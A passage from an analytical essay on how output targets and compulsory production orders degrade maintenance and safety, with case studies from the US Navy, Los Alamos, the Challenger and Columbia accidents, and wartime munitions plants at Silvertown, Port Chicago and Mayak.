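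Among the Japan-based crews, the share of warfare certifications that had expired, which cover seamanship as well as combat, rose from 7 per cent in January 2015 to 37 per cent by June 2017. More than two-thirds of the certifications expired by June 2017 had lapsed at least five months earlier. The Maritime Executive's *USS Fitzgerald, McCain Lacked Training Certifications* (2017) reports that Fitzgerald lacked all ten of its certifications and McCain lacked six of ten, although the Navy objected to those findings. Both ships had worse records than the average warship in the Pacific, according to WTKR's *US Navy ships in deadly collisions had dismal training records* (2017). A crew with an expired certification may still have the skill, but it hasn't recently demonstrated it.

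The Navy also counts degraded or broken equipment in casualty reports. Between 2009 and 2014, the daily average rose from 13.5 to 29.2 for ships based overseas and from 15.5 to 26.2 for those based in the United States. These increases suggest that the fleet was wearing out faster than crews and shipyards could repair it, although the reports cover known defects rather than latent ones.

Late repairs then took time from training. From 2011 to 2016, maintenance overran on 107 of 169 cruisers and destroyers, making them unavailable for 6,603 days when they should have been available. Pendleton attributed this mainly to the ships' poor condition after more than a decade of heavy use and deferred maintenance. This is close to the capability trap, since postponing repairs had made later repairs longer and left less time to prepare crews.

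The Navy had also cut crews in the early 2000s to save money. The ships' condition declined with fewer sailors to look after them, and the extra operating and support costs exceeded any savings on personnel. A 2014 Navy study found that sailors were on duty for 108 hours a week, compared with the 81 allotted. The study was not specific to the two ships that collided, but such long hours add a risk of fatigue to any gaps in training.

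Pendleton testified before the Navy had published its findings on the collisions, so his figures show that safety practice had worsened, but not that this caused the deaths. The accident record also suggests a decline in safety practice. The Navy had four major accidents at sea between January and August 2017, and three involved ships based at Yokosuka in Japan. Ships based there made up about 5 per cent of the fleet. Even if each sailed three times as much as other ships, they would account for only about 13 per cent of the sailing. But they may also sail in more crowded waters, and four accidents are too few to measure a rate.

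### The US nuclear weapons complex

For decades, US government plants made plutonium and tritium for nuclear weapons on schedules set by military needs. In 1988 the Department of Energy, which owned the plants, shut down its reactors at Savannah River because of safety problems. In 1989 federal agents searched for evidence of environmental crimes at Rocky Flats, the Colorado factory that made plutonium pits (the cores of nuclear weapons). Pit production there stopped later that year. Energy Secretary James Watkins acknowledged the same year that his department's culture had treated production and a safe environment as incompatible goals. His admission is good evidence of the department's priorities, but it does not show how much more dangerous those priorities made the plants.

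An independent agency, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, has overseen safety at these sites since 1988. Its inspectors' reports now describe in detail another push for production, at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. The laboratory makes pits in PF-4, the country's only active plutonium-handling facility. Congress has set a quota of 30 pits a year. Exchange Monitor's *Los Alamos plutonium facility moves into 24/7 operations, DNFSB reports* (2025) gives the deadline as 2026, while KUNM's *U.S. underestimates peril if Los Alamos were to leak plutonium, study says* (2026) gives it as 2030.

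The law sets the output, and Triad National Security, the contractor that runs Los Alamos National Laboratory, decided that meeting it required continuous operations. Triad extended round-the-clock work to weekends in April 2025. The main reason, according to the laboratory's *TA-55 24/7 shift information*, was to install new equipment while pit production continued. Workers do four 10-hour shifts a week, far fewer hours than in the British munitions factories, but the laboratory planned to fill the shifts with about 400 existing employees while it continued hiring.

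Spreading staff over more hours can leave night shifts short of help. In the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Los Alamos Activity Report for the Week Ending March 21, 2025* (2025), inspectors judged that a day crew had handled a water leak more effectively than a recent night crew had handled a similar problem, because more resources were available during the day. The Board's report of 24 April 2026 describes a waste bag that split during a night shift that month and contaminated a corridor. After a similar bag split in 2025, Triad had ordered workers to use three layers of bags or thicker ones for sharp waste. The bag that split in 2026 had three layers, so that fix was not enough.

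Maintenance crews also made mistakes on the ventilation system that helps keep plutonium inside the building. In March 2026 workers found a broken pipe on one of its pressure instruments. Engineers asked for a brass part of the second-highest quality grade, but maintenance workers fitted a steel part of the lowest grade and nobody told the operators. Triad then planned to stock enough high-grade spares for urgent repairs, according to the Board's report of 17 April 2026.

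In May workers blocked a ventilation duct during a fan replacement, again without telling the operators. The operators discovered the blockage the next day and declared a violation of the safety requirements. The Board's report of 15 May 2026 mentions two earlier cases in which operators missed the required precautions. One was in 2021, years before the weekend shifts began, so continuous work cannot be the whole explanation.

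Training fell behind too. Triad introduced new qualifications for construction supervisors and managers in late 2025 and extended the deadline several times. In March 2026 it found that most of them had not completed the qualifications and paused all work on plutonium infrastructure in the area, according to the Board's report for the week ending 27 March. The pause shows that Triad could still stop some work despite the quota.

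Routine inspections of the ventilation system at PF-4 took place on time, but many of the faults they found remained unrepaired for years. The Department of Energy set no deadline for repairs and did not require anyone to analyse the combined effect of the faults. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Los Alamos National Laboratory Resident Inspectors Activity Report* (2026) nevertheless shows that Triad reduced the number of outstanding faults from 61 at the end of 2024 to 11 at the end of 2025. Triad also extended operations to seven days a week during 2025. A facility can therefore work longer hours and still reduce its defects if its managers set aside enough time and people for repairs.

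Larger safety improvements have been slower. The Board's staff concluded in *Review of the Los Alamos Plutonium Facility Documented Safety Analysis* (2025) that many upgrades to PF-4's safety systems ran late "due to inconsistent funding and other reasons". The campaign group Nuclear Watch New Mexico quotes this passage in *LANL Prioritizes Plutonium "Pit" Bomb Core Production Over Safety*, and makes a stronger claim in that title than the staff did.

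In June 2026 a furnace caught fire at Los Alamos's plutonium facility inside a glovebox, a sealed box in which workers handle plutonium through built-in gloves. Nuclear Newswire (2026) reported in *Fire in glovebox at LANL plutonium facility sparks safety discussion* that the furnace held a resin with no nuclear material and that workers had left the room, as their permit allowed. Horwath (2026) reported in *Federal safety board raises concerns about glove box fire at Los Alamos* that it was the fourth preventable glovebox fire since 2023 and that most of the facility's gloveboxes lack automatic fire suppression.

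Outside checks weakened while the work expanded. According to the Board's report of 29 May 2026, the federal office that supervises Triad had only about 75 per cent of its planned staff, and the staffing plan did not allow for the faster pace of work. In July the Board told Congress that the Department of Energy had explicitly refused it access to safety meetings and documents eight times in six months. It also reported that a team working to speed up pit production was chartered to consider reducing some safety requirements. The Board has since stopped posting its inspectors' weekly reports while it works with the department on checking documents for sensitive information, according to Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*.

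In *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*, Spaulding and Asplund (2026) accuse the government of cutting corners on safety. The government's nuclear security agency maintains that PF-4 has robust safety programmes, KUNM reported. The inspectors' reports cannot show whether accidents have become more likely, because they describe faults without comparing them with the amount of work done. They do support the narrower criticism that training, staffing and safety upgrades have not kept up with production.

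### Dilution of skill

Rapid expansion can add defects even if nobody skips maintenance. Britain diluted its skilled labour during the First World War by dividing engineering jobs into simpler tasks that newcomers could learn in short factory courses. The remaining skilled men supervised the newcomers or checked their work. Shell output reached 76 million in 1917, more than 150 times the 1914 figure.

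In the defect model, newcomers can raise a, because they damage equipment more often, and lower b, because they find and repair fewer faults in an hour. Suppose a rises from 0.1 to 0.12 and b falls from 2 to 1.5. Defects grow by 7.2 a week under the old schedule of 160 running hours and 8 maintenance hours. The plant needs about 12.4 hours of maintenance a week to keep defects level, but the government wants it to stop less.

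Dilution suited shell-making because a newcomer could learn one operation and repeat it all day. Repair work is harder to divide, since each fault may be different and the mechanic first has to work out what is wrong. Skilled men who supervised newcomers also had less time for repairs. Britain's output figures show that dilution produced shells, but they don't measure its effect on the condition of the machines.

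Pendleton testified that in 2016, 32 per cent of employees at the US Navy's public shipyards had fewer than five years' experience, and that officials expected them to need several years to become fully productive. At another Los Alamos facility, a crew released a small, harmless amount of radioactive tritium gas in March 2026 because valves were in the wrong positions. According to the Board, possible causes included an unclear procedure, distraction from nearby work, and the fact that the crew had never done the task before.

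### Plants that run continuously with reserves

Many power stations and refineries run day and night for months without a serious accident, so continuous running does not by itself ruin maintenance. These plants avoid the conflict between running and repair by keeping spare equipment and staff. If a plant needs one pump and has two, each can run for 84 hours a week and gain 8.4 defects at the original rate. Mechanics need 4.2 hours to fix the defects in each pump, and can do so while the other is running. The plant can then pump for all 168 hours of the week without defects building up.

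With extra crews, one crew can train to maintain its skills while the others work. Some equipment has no spare, so owners schedule outages to repair it. Operators of commercial nuclear reactors, for example, make such repairs during refueling outages.

The BP refinery at Lima, Ohio, improved its maintenance without giving up continuous production. According to Repenning and Sterman, cost cutting in the 1980s had pushed the refinery into the capability trap. In 1994 it adopted a programme like Du Pont's, and its maintenance costs rose by 30 per cent in the first six months. Pump failures fell from more than 640 in 1991 to 131 in 1998, and safety incidents fell to a quarter of their earlier level. The usual gain may be smaller, because Repenning and Sterman chose Lima as a success story to illustrate their argument, and the figures came from conference papers about the programme.

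A government order is therefore most dangerous to maintenance when it uses up the reserve. If officials see an idle pump as wasted capacity and demand that both pumps run, output may rise sharply, but mechanics can no longer repair one without cutting production. An order also uses up the reserve when it cancels an outage or moves the training crew onto the line. Los Alamos cites the commercial nuclear industry as a model for its round-the-clock work, but other power stations can supply a reactor's customers while it refuels. No other American plant can make pits while PF-4 is shut.

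## Output targets and the acceptance of known defects

When a plant has no spare equipment and no time to stop, its managers find defects they can't repair at once. They have to judge whether each one is serious enough to justify missing the target. The target affects that judgement even when nobody means to take a risk, because stopping is certain to reduce output immediately, while the harm from carrying on may never come.

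Suppose that replacing a worn seal means losing a day's output, and that the seal has a 1 in 500 chance of failing in any week. A manager who keeps production running for another week will avoid a failure 499 times out of 500. If he leaves ten such seals in place for a year, the chance that at least one fails is about 65 per cent. But he never weighs that yearly risk, because he decides about one seal and one week at a time, and each of those 520 decisions looks reasonable.

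### Drift toward the boundary

Jens Rasmussen, who studied industrial risk at Risø National Laboratory, thought that such small decisions explained major accidents better than individual blunders did. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he described the possible ways of doing a job as a space with three edges. The firm fails economically past one edge, the workload becomes unacceptable past another, and the work becomes unsafe past the third. Managers demand efficiency to avoid economic failure, and workers find easier methods to avoid overload. Both tend to move the work toward the edge of safety.

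People also vary how they work from day to day, which Rasmussen compared to the random motion of gas molecules, and in doing so they find quicker methods. Suppose a crew takes 60 minutes to test a valve and, unknown to anyone, a test shorter than 35 minutes misses some faults. Each month the crew finds a way to save two minutes, nothing goes wrong, and the shorter test becomes normal. After 13 months the test takes 34 minutes and is short enough to miss faults, although nobody decided to make it unsafe.

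Hazardous plants usually have several layers of defence, which make the drift harder to notice. If a crew neglects one safeguard, nothing happens as long as the others work. If a plant has three independent safeguards, and each fails once in every 100 times it is needed, all three fail together once in a million times. If each department then lets its own safeguard become ten times less reliable, all three fail together once in 1,000 times, so the danger has grown a thousandfold.

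Rasmussen gives the example of the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. Extra equipment and heavily loaded trucks had reduced its stability, and it carried too many passengers. The crew was working under time pressure, with a docking procedure that had changed when the ferry was transferred to Zeebrugge. These conditions resulted from decisions made by different people at different times, each trying to save money or effort in one part of the business. None of them could easily see the combined effect.

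Rasmussen also warned against treating broken rules as the cause of an accident. People rarely follow instructions exactly, even in nuclear power stations, and civil servants can stage a strike by obeying every rule. An inquiry can therefore nearly always find someone who broke a rule. Rasmussen argued that if that person had behaved perfectly, some other ordinary slip would probably have set off the accident later.

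His account came largely from accidents, so it can't show how often work drifts toward the boundary without crossing it. He also attributed the disasters at Chernobyl, Bhopal, Flixborough and Zeebrugge to pressure for cost-effectiveness in a competitive environment. But the Soviet state owned the Chernobyl plant, which had no commercial rivals. If work drifted there too, a production plan can presumably push it toward the boundary as a market does.

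A safety campaign can counter pressure to produce, but Rasmussen thought it worked only for as long as people kept it up. A wider safety margin may not last either, because people adapt and use up the extra room. He preferred to show people where the boundary of safe operation lay and let them practise working near it. That is difficult with a new technology because often nobody knows where the boundary is.

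### Normalization of deviance

The American sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalization of deviance" for the gradual acceptance of a known departure from a safety standard because nothing has gone wrong so far. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA history volume, summarises her argument that pressure to produce, deference to rank and a habit of following rules made this possible at the agency. The people involved recorded each anomaly, analysed it and sent it through the proper reviews, and each approval to fly made the next one easier.

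Vaughan's account differs from the theory that managers are "amoral calculators", who knowingly take dangerous actions because they expect to benefit. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which applies her idea to AI laboratories, stresses that the managers who launched the space shuttle Challenger sincerely believed it was safe. The difference matters for prevention because heavier penalties may deter managers who knowingly take risks, but have little effect on those who believe they are complying.

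A run of successes is weaker evidence of safety than it feels. Challenger was lost on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. If every flight had carried a 1 in 25 risk of disaster, the chance of completing the first 24 safely would have been 0.96 to the 24th power, or about 38 per cent. Even a risk of nearly 12 per cent per flight would have produced 24 successes about one time in twenty. The first 24 flights therefore could not show that the shuttle was safe, and they were even weaker evidence that it was safe to fly in unusual weather.

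### The O-rings on the space shuttle

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift the space shuttle. Their manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, built them in segments and sealed each joint with two rubber O-rings, so that the secondary ring would hold the hot gas if the primary failed. On 28 January 1986, a joint on one of Challenger's boosters leaked. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

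The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reported that neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. When it did, managers raised the amount of damage they considered acceptable.

| Date | Finding | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | The joint opened under pressure instead of closing | Thiokol and NASA kept the basic joint design |
| November 1981 | Hot gas eroded a primary ring by 0.053 inches | Managers did not report it to the next top-level flight review |
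| February 1984 | Gas eroded primary rings in two joints | Managers accepted erosion up to a predicted maximum of 0.090 inches |
| January 1985 | Gas passed primary rings during the coldest launch so far | Thiokol's resolution was "accept risk" |
| April 1985 | A primary ring eroded by 0.171 inches and never sealed | NASA imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for each flight |

The 1984 standard left a margin of about 5 per cent. Thiokol had calculated that gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and had shown in the laboratory that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches missing. A year later one ring failed to seal, which the calculation had not allowed for, and it lost nearly twice the predicted maximum.

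The badly eroded ring was in a nozzle joint that inspectors had tested for leaks at 100 pounds per square inch. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, believed that a bad seal had caused the erosion, that putty in the joint had hidden it during the test, and that a test at 200 pounds would have exposed it. The astronaut Sally Ride, a member of the Commission, suggested that if the erosion analysis had failed for this joint, it was suspect for the others too.

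The stronger leak test also caused damage by blowing holes in the putty, which let jets of hot gas reach the rings. As NASA raised the test pressure for nozzle joints from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds, the share of flights with damaged nozzle rings rose from 12 to 56 and then 88 per cent. Thiokol and NASA knew that the test could cause holes but kept the higher pressure to check that the rings could seal. They could therefore regard some erosion as a side effect of a precaution.

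Schedule pressure can't have started all of the problems with the shuttle's booster joint. NASA chose Thiokol in 1973 largely because of cost, and the joint's flaw appeared in a test four years later. The first O-ring erosion occurred on the shuttle's second flight, before NASA began to speed up launches in 1982. The faster schedule may have made the flaw harder to correct, but engineers had objected to the flaw, and managers had tolerated it, long before.

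### From proving safety to proving danger

On the evening before the launch, forecasters expected a temperature of about 26 degrees Fahrenheit at lift-off. No shuttle had flown with its O-rings colder than 53 degrees. Thiokol's engineers feared that cold rubber would move too slowly to seal the joint, and the company recommended in a teleconference with NASA that they wait for warmer weather.

The Presidential Commission reconstructed the argument from testimony. Mulloy disputed the engineers' reasoning. His colleague George Hardy said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's managers left the call for about half an hour. One of them told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol then recommended launching over the objections of its engineers Roger Boisjoly and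 Arnold Thompson.

Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that it was ready to fly, but that night he found himself trying to prove that the motor would not work, and could not. Boisjoly described the same reversal. He had seen far more soot behind the rings after the coldest flight than after a warm one, but he had no data to quantify his concern.

A decision can depend on which side has to prove its case, even if everyone agrees on the evidence. Suppose an engineer estimates a 10 per cent chance that a seal will fail. That estimate is enough to stop the launch if launching requires proof that the risk is below 1 per cent, but the launch goes ahead if delaying it requires proof that the seal will probably fail. The choice of rule matters more when less is known, because neither side can prove much.

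A demand to prove danger may also be impossible to meet. The physicist Richard Feynman, another member of the Commission, pointed out that the engineers could not have proved that the seals would fail in the cold, because five of them held even on the day of the accident.

Better use of existing data would have strengthened the engineers' case. The managers compared temperatures only among flights with damaged rings and saw no pattern. With the undamaged flights included, the data showed that rings were damaged on all four flights at 63 degrees or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66 degrees or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven damaged ones was about 1 in 300. Even so, this pattern did not prove that a ring would fail completely.

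Witnesses disagreed about how much the pressure affected Thiokol. Boisjoly thought his managers were under great pressure to launch. Jerry Mason, the senior manager at the meeting, said NASA's remarks had made little difference to him. Their accounts agree more closely that the burden of proof was reversed than on why it was.

### Fewer reports of minor faults

Targets can also lead people to report fewer faults. Writing up a loose fitting takes time from production, and the report may lead to an inspection that takes more. If the fault is harmless, as most are, the worker has slowed the job for no visible benefit. Managers who see fewer reports may then conclude that they can safely ask for more production. Rasmussen compared safety management to a control system, which can perform no better than the instruments that measure its results.

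At NASA, faults that engineers had recorded in detail became less prominent as reports moved up the hierarchy. In February 1985, Thiokol gave Marshall its most detailed analysis so far of the O-ring erosion, including the effect of cold. At the top-level review two weeks later, the erosion was mentioned only once, as acceptable, with no reference to temperature. Damage from a flight that October was not mentioned at the top-level review for the next flight.

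The defect then came off the list because of a target for closing old problems. In December 1985 a Marshall official wanted to close problems that had been open for six months or more, including the O-rings. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, wrote a memo giving 17 reasons to close the O-ring problem, although his team was still trying to fix it. When the Presidential Commission asked him why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Staff marked the problem as closed five days before the launch. Mulloy testified that this was a mistake and that he had rejected the request to close it.

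The two most senior managers of the shuttle programme did not know about the launch constraint or its six waivers when they reviewed the flight on 15 January. NASA's rules required Marshall to report launch constraints to the level above, but it apparently had not done so. NASA's safety programme was supposed to prevent such failures of communication, but the Presidential Commission found that it "fell short" for this flight. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, notes that the Commission blamed managers at Marshall and Thiokol who knew, or should have known, about the hazard and did not tell senior officials.

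The people who left a fault out of a review may not have thought they were hiding anything. If they had already accepted the fault as normal, it no longer seemed worth a senior manager's time.

### What the Challenger inquiry attributed to the schedule

In 1982 President Reagan made the shuttle the main launch vehicle for both military and civil government missions, and NASA set out to make its flights routine. An early plan called for one flight a week. In 1985 NASA flew only nine missions and had 15 scheduled for 1986, but it was projecting 24 a year by 1990. After the Challenger accident, the National Academies judged that the three remaining shuttles could sustain eight to ten flights a year from Florida.

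The Presidential Commission concluded that even nine flights had strained the programme. Only 32,000 of 50,000 required spare parts had arrived by early 1986, after NASA postponed purchases to save money. Technicians took 45 parts from other shuttles to prepare Challenger for its last flight, and each exchange risked damaging something. Many contract workers worked 72-hour weeks. Fatigue and shift work contributed to a serious loss of liquid oxygen less than five minutes before a planned lift-off on 6 January.

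The shorter gap between flights was more directly connected to the O-rings. NASA held Challenger's top-level review on 15 January, while the previous shuttle was still in orbit. Four days later, inspectors found erosion on that shuttle's boosters, too late for the review, although Marshall had the finding the day before Challenger's launch. Since managers had already accepted similar damage many times, one more report might not have changed their minds.

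The schedule also affected the Centaur, a rocket stage that two shuttles were due to carry in May 1986. If the missions missed their launch dates, they would have to wait a year for the planets to line up again. Safety reviewers still had concerns about the Centaur's fuel, and NASA had planned improvements for a later military version but left them out of the first two stages because of the rush. After the Challenger accident grounded the shuttles, NASA allotted more than 75 million dollars to add improvements to those two stages. The deadline no longer applied, but the accident had also made people more cautious, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the deadline.

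The Commission rejected rumours of pressure from outside NASA to launch. Everyone with a key role in the decision testified under oath that there had been none. But the Commission also found a longer-term pressure on the whole programme. According to a recommendation reprinted in NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations*, the country's reliance on the shuttle created a "relentless pressure" to fly more often. A government can thus create production pressure without ordering any particular launch.

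How much the schedule affected the fatal decision to launch is a matter of judgement. According to the Commission, the decision-makers would probably not have launched if they had known all the facts. The immediate failure was therefore poor communication. The flight rate gave managers less time to learn from each flight and made grounding the shuttles more disruptive. But the Commission could not say whether managers would have fixed the joint under an easier schedule.

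### Columbia and the space-station date

The shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003 as it returned to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank during launch and damaged a wing. Foam had struck shuttles on earlier flights without destroying one, and managers had come to see these strikes as a maintenance problem.

In 2002, NASA was trying to launch a major section of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004. That October, foam hit a shuttle's booster, and managers let the next two flights, the second of which was Columbia's, go ahead before anyone had finished studying the problem. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that the 2004 date had influenced many decisions in the months before Columbia's launch, and might subtly have influenced how managers handled both that foam strike and the later one on Columbia.

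Columbia was on a science mission that NASA had repeatedly postponed, and it was not going to the station. The Board did not claim that NASA had rushed the launch to meet the date. The schedule mattered because treating foam as a serious danger could have grounded the flights to the station.

The Board also found normalization of deviance at NASA, but this does not independently confirm Vaughan's theory. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* notes that she wrote most of the report's chapter comparing the two accidents. The repetition is still striking because NASA knew what had happened to Challenger and had changed its procedures afterwards.

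### Evidence from ships and mines

Two shuttle disasters can't show how large the effect of a target usually is. Records of many ships or mines come closer.

American shipyards built more than 2,700 Liberty cargo ships during the Second World War, and some of their welded hulls cracked. In a 2001 study, the economist Peter Thompson compared fracture and production records. He found that quality fell as yards built faster and used less labour per ship, so part of their productivity gain came from building lower-quality hulls. This is consistent with the idea that faster work leaves hidden defects, some of which appear only at sea. But the steel became brittle in cold water and the design concentrated stress at the corners of the hatches, so faster work was at most one cause of the cracks. Thompson's study compares faster with slower wartime building, not compelled with voluntary production.

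In a more recent case, Chinese authorities ordered coal mines to raise output during power shortages in late 2021. Officially reported coal-mine deaths rose by more than a third in 2022, while output rose by about a tenth, so deaths per tonne increased by roughly a quarter. However, 2021 had been an unusually safe year, and the 2022 death rate was still below that of 2020. There was also no comparable group of mines outside the order, and mine owners may conceal deaths. The figures are therefore weak evidence that the order caused harm.

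### Pressure without an order

Private firms with no government quota show a similar pattern. Charles, Johnson, Stephens and Lee studied American metal mines, using changes in world mineral prices that no single mine could control. When the price of a mine's product rose, so did its injury rate and safety violations. Extra cash can improve safety by giving a mine more to spend on it, and price changes that brought in cash without making extra output more valuable did reduce injuries. This suggests that the danger came from the higher cost of pausing production. The main weakness of this evidence is that booms can also bring in inexperienced workers, as wartime expansion did.

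Caskey and Ozel (2017) looked at financial targets instead. They found that injury rates were roughly a tenth higher at American companies that just met or narrowly beat stock analysts' profit forecasts than at those that missed the forecasts or beat them comfortably. The companies that barely reached their forecasts also had heavier workloads and unusually low discretionary spending. The study was observational, and these companies may differ in other ways. Still, a manager who can't reach a target without cutting something is in much the same position whether investors or a ministry set it.

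Commercial pressure has also contributed to disasters. Barkett and colleagues describe how competition with Airbus led Boeing to modify its old 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. Boeing then gave increasing authority to flight-control software that relied on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable on its own. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019. Barkett and colleagues also cite a review of 33 studies that found signs of similar drift in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail.

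Targets therefore seem to affect judgement mostly through production pressure, whether or not they are compulsory. Mines and listed companies responded to this pressure without being ordered to produce, and NASA's managers responded to a flight rate that their own agency had projected. None of this evidence measures how much worse a compulsory target is than a commercial one of the same size, though a commercial target is easier to abandon.

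## Orders that remove the choice to stop

Managers can choose to miss a commercial target and accept the financial loss, but a government order can remove that choice. Long hours, neglected repairs and demanding targets also occur in firms under no such order. Losing the choice to stop happens only under compulsion, and it matters most when someone has already seen the danger.

### What stop-work authority does

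A crane driver uses stop-work authority when he refuses to lift a load in high wind. A company uses it when it stops a production line after an accident, or when it pauses some training of its latest models, as the AI developer OpenAI did in 2026.

The choice to stop is useful mainly because it lets people act on a suspicion before they can prove it. Thiokol's engineers couldn't prove that cold O-rings would fail, but they wouldn't have needed proof if a rule had let them halt the Challenger launch on reasonable doubt.

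Stops of this kind can be worthwhile even though most respond to false alarms. Suppose a stop costs a plant 100,000 dollars, an explosion costs 20 million, and one alarm in 50 is real. Stopping for every alarm then costs 5 million dollars for each explosion it prevents. Stopping remains worthwhile as long as more than one alarm in 200 is real, so managers can be right to keep stopping even if every alarm they have seen was false.

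Workers will not use the power to stop work if they expect to be punished for it. In 1974 two men at a Whirlpool appliance factory in Ohio refused to step onto a wire screen high above the floor, days after a colleague had fallen through it to his death. Their foreman sent them home without pay and reprimanded them. Ruling on their case in 1980, the Supreme Court upheld a federal rule that protects workers who refuse a task, but only if they reasonably fear death or serious injury and have no time to call an inspector. The rule doesn't require employers to pay workers for the hours they refuse to work.

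### What an order can take away

An order to keep producing can remove a firm's power to stop. An engineer who wants to stop a line normally has to convince his manager. Under an order, the manager may then have to convince an official who is responsible for supplying a war, has never seen the plant and lives far from it. Even a sympathetic official takes time to reply, and a leak can become a fire in minutes.

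Workers can lose the power to refuse or to leave. The British leaving certificate made it hard to quit a munitions works, and for soldiers and sailors refusing an order is a crime. However, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 13917* (2020), the meatpacking order, states that the DPA's power to compel contracts excludes contracts of employment. A president can therefore use that power to order a firm to fill a contract, but not to order its employees to come to work.

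An order can also remove legal liability. Under section 707 of the DPA, nobody is liable for damages or penalties that result "directly or indirectly" from complying with an order under the act, even if a court later rules the order invalid. In 1996 the Supreme Court held that this gives firms a defence against claims but does not require the government to reimburse them. The law is less settled on how far section 707 protects a firm from an injured worker's claim than from a customer's claim over a late delivery.

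Immunity from damages can change whether it is cheaper for a firm to stop or keep running. Suppose that stopping for a repair costs 60,000 dollars, and that running on carries a 1 in 500 chance of an accident with 50 million dollars in damages. The expected damages are 100,000 dollars, so stopping is cheaper if the firm has to pay them. With full immunity, running on is cheaper, though the firm's reputation and its managers' consciences still give it some reason to stop. Governments have a good reason to grant immunity, since it seems unfair to bankrupt a firm for a risk that the government chose. A government could avoid that unfairness by accepting the liability itself, which would also give whoever issues the order a reason to consider the danger.

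Secrecy can remove outside scrutiny. Neighbours can't object to a hazard they don't know about, and operators of other plants can't learn from an accident that the government conceals.

### Silvertown, 1917

In 1915 the War Office wanted the chemical company Brunner Mond to purify TNT at its idle caustic soda plant in Silvertown, a crowded industrial district of east London. The company objected, but the government insisted, and the work began that September. Emergency law already allowed the government to take over factories, so an outright refusal would probably not have lasted.

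Francis Freeth, the company's chief scientist, had devised the purification process and thought it plainly dangerous. He later recalled that his team wrote to Silvertown every month to warn that the plant would blow up sooner or later. They were told that the TNT was worth the risk. By 1916 the company was also purifying TNT at Gadbrook in Cheshire, away from dense housing, but production at Silvertown continued.

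On the evening of 19 January 1917, a fire broke out at the Silvertown works, and about 50 tons of TNT exploded. The blast killed 73 people, injured more than 400 and damaged tens of thousands of buildings. The chief chemist, Andrea Angel, died trying to fight the fire.

A government inquiry could not establish what had started it. The investigators judged the site unsuitable for such work and criticised the plant's managers for storing TNT in unsafe containers close to the process. The government kept their report secret until the 1950s.

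The decision to work with TNT among houses, which the company had opposed, therefore helps explain why so many people outside the factory were in danger. It does not explain the fire, and nobody had ordered the managers to use poor containers. Freeth recalled his warnings after they had come true, which weakens his account, but his company objected to the site before the disaster.

### Port Chicago, 1944

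At Port Chicago, a US Navy base near San Francisco, sailors loaded bombs and shells onto ships day and night. Nearly all the loaders were Black, and all their officers were white. The Navy had given the men no proper training in handling explosives.

The target was 10 tons per hatch per hour, which most of the loading officers thought too high. In the months before July 1944 the crews averaged about 8.2 tons, and even professional dockworkers at the nearby Mare Island yard managed only about 8.7. The base commander, Captain Merrill Kinne, posted each crew's tonnage on a chalkboard, and junior officers bet on their own crews.

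Outsiders with relevant experience objected. Commander Paul Cronk, a Coast Guard officer, warned Kinne that conditions were ripe for disaster. When the Navy would not change its methods, Cronk withdrew his men, but the Coast Guard couldn't stop the loading. The Navy also declined the dockworkers' union's offer to train the sailors.

On 17 July 1944 a ship carrying more than 4,000 tons of explosives blew up at the pier, killing 320 people, 202 of them Black sailors. Everyone close enough to see the cause died. A naval court of inquiry cleared the officers, although its judge advocate warned that loading explosives should never be a competition.

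About three weeks later, the Navy ordered the surviving loaders back to the same kind of work at Mare Island, and 258 of them refused. Many said they would obey any other order but were afraid to handle ammunition. After an admiral told them that mutiny in wartime carried the death penalty, most agreed to return, but the Navy still court-martialled them for disobedience. It tried the remaining 50 for mutiny, convicted them all, and sentenced them to between 8 and 15 years in prison. It released nearly all of them in January 1946 and exonerated the men in 2024.

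The sailors refused to load only after the explosion, so the threat of a mutiny charge did not visibly cause the deaths. But it shows what a sailor would have risked by refusing on 16 July. The effects of racial discrimination are also hard to separate from those of compulsion here, because the Navy had assigned this work to Black sailors in segregated crews and might have trained white crews better or listened to them sooner.

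### Mayak, from 1948

The Soviet Union made its first plutonium at Mayak, a secret complex in the southern Urals whose first reactor started in June 1948. Lavrenty Beria, who had long run the secret police, oversaw the bomb project. The workers lived in a closed town and needed permission to leave.

In January 1949 corroded tubes forced managers to shut down the reactor at Mayak. They could discard the uranium inside or remove it by hand for reuse, and the project's leaders decided to save it because uranium was scarce. Workers spent more than a month pulling out tens of thousands of highly radioactive slugs, often without adequate protection. Equipment failure could still stop production, but the hurry to restart made even the repair dangerous.

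Reactor workers received an average external dose of about 0.94 sieverts in 1949, according to published dose records. This was roughly three times the plant's own annual limit and 47 times the maximum yearly average of 0.02 sieverts that international guidelines now recommend. At the plant that separated plutonium from spent fuel, the average reached about 1.13 sieverts in 1951. Many workers developed chronic radiation sickness.

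The objections are harder to trace than at Silvertown or Port Chicago. Angelina Guskova, a doctor at the plant, recalled urging managers to move sick workers to cleaner jobs, and some workers did move. But the doctors could not halt production, and they had no independent inspector, free union or newspaper to turn to.

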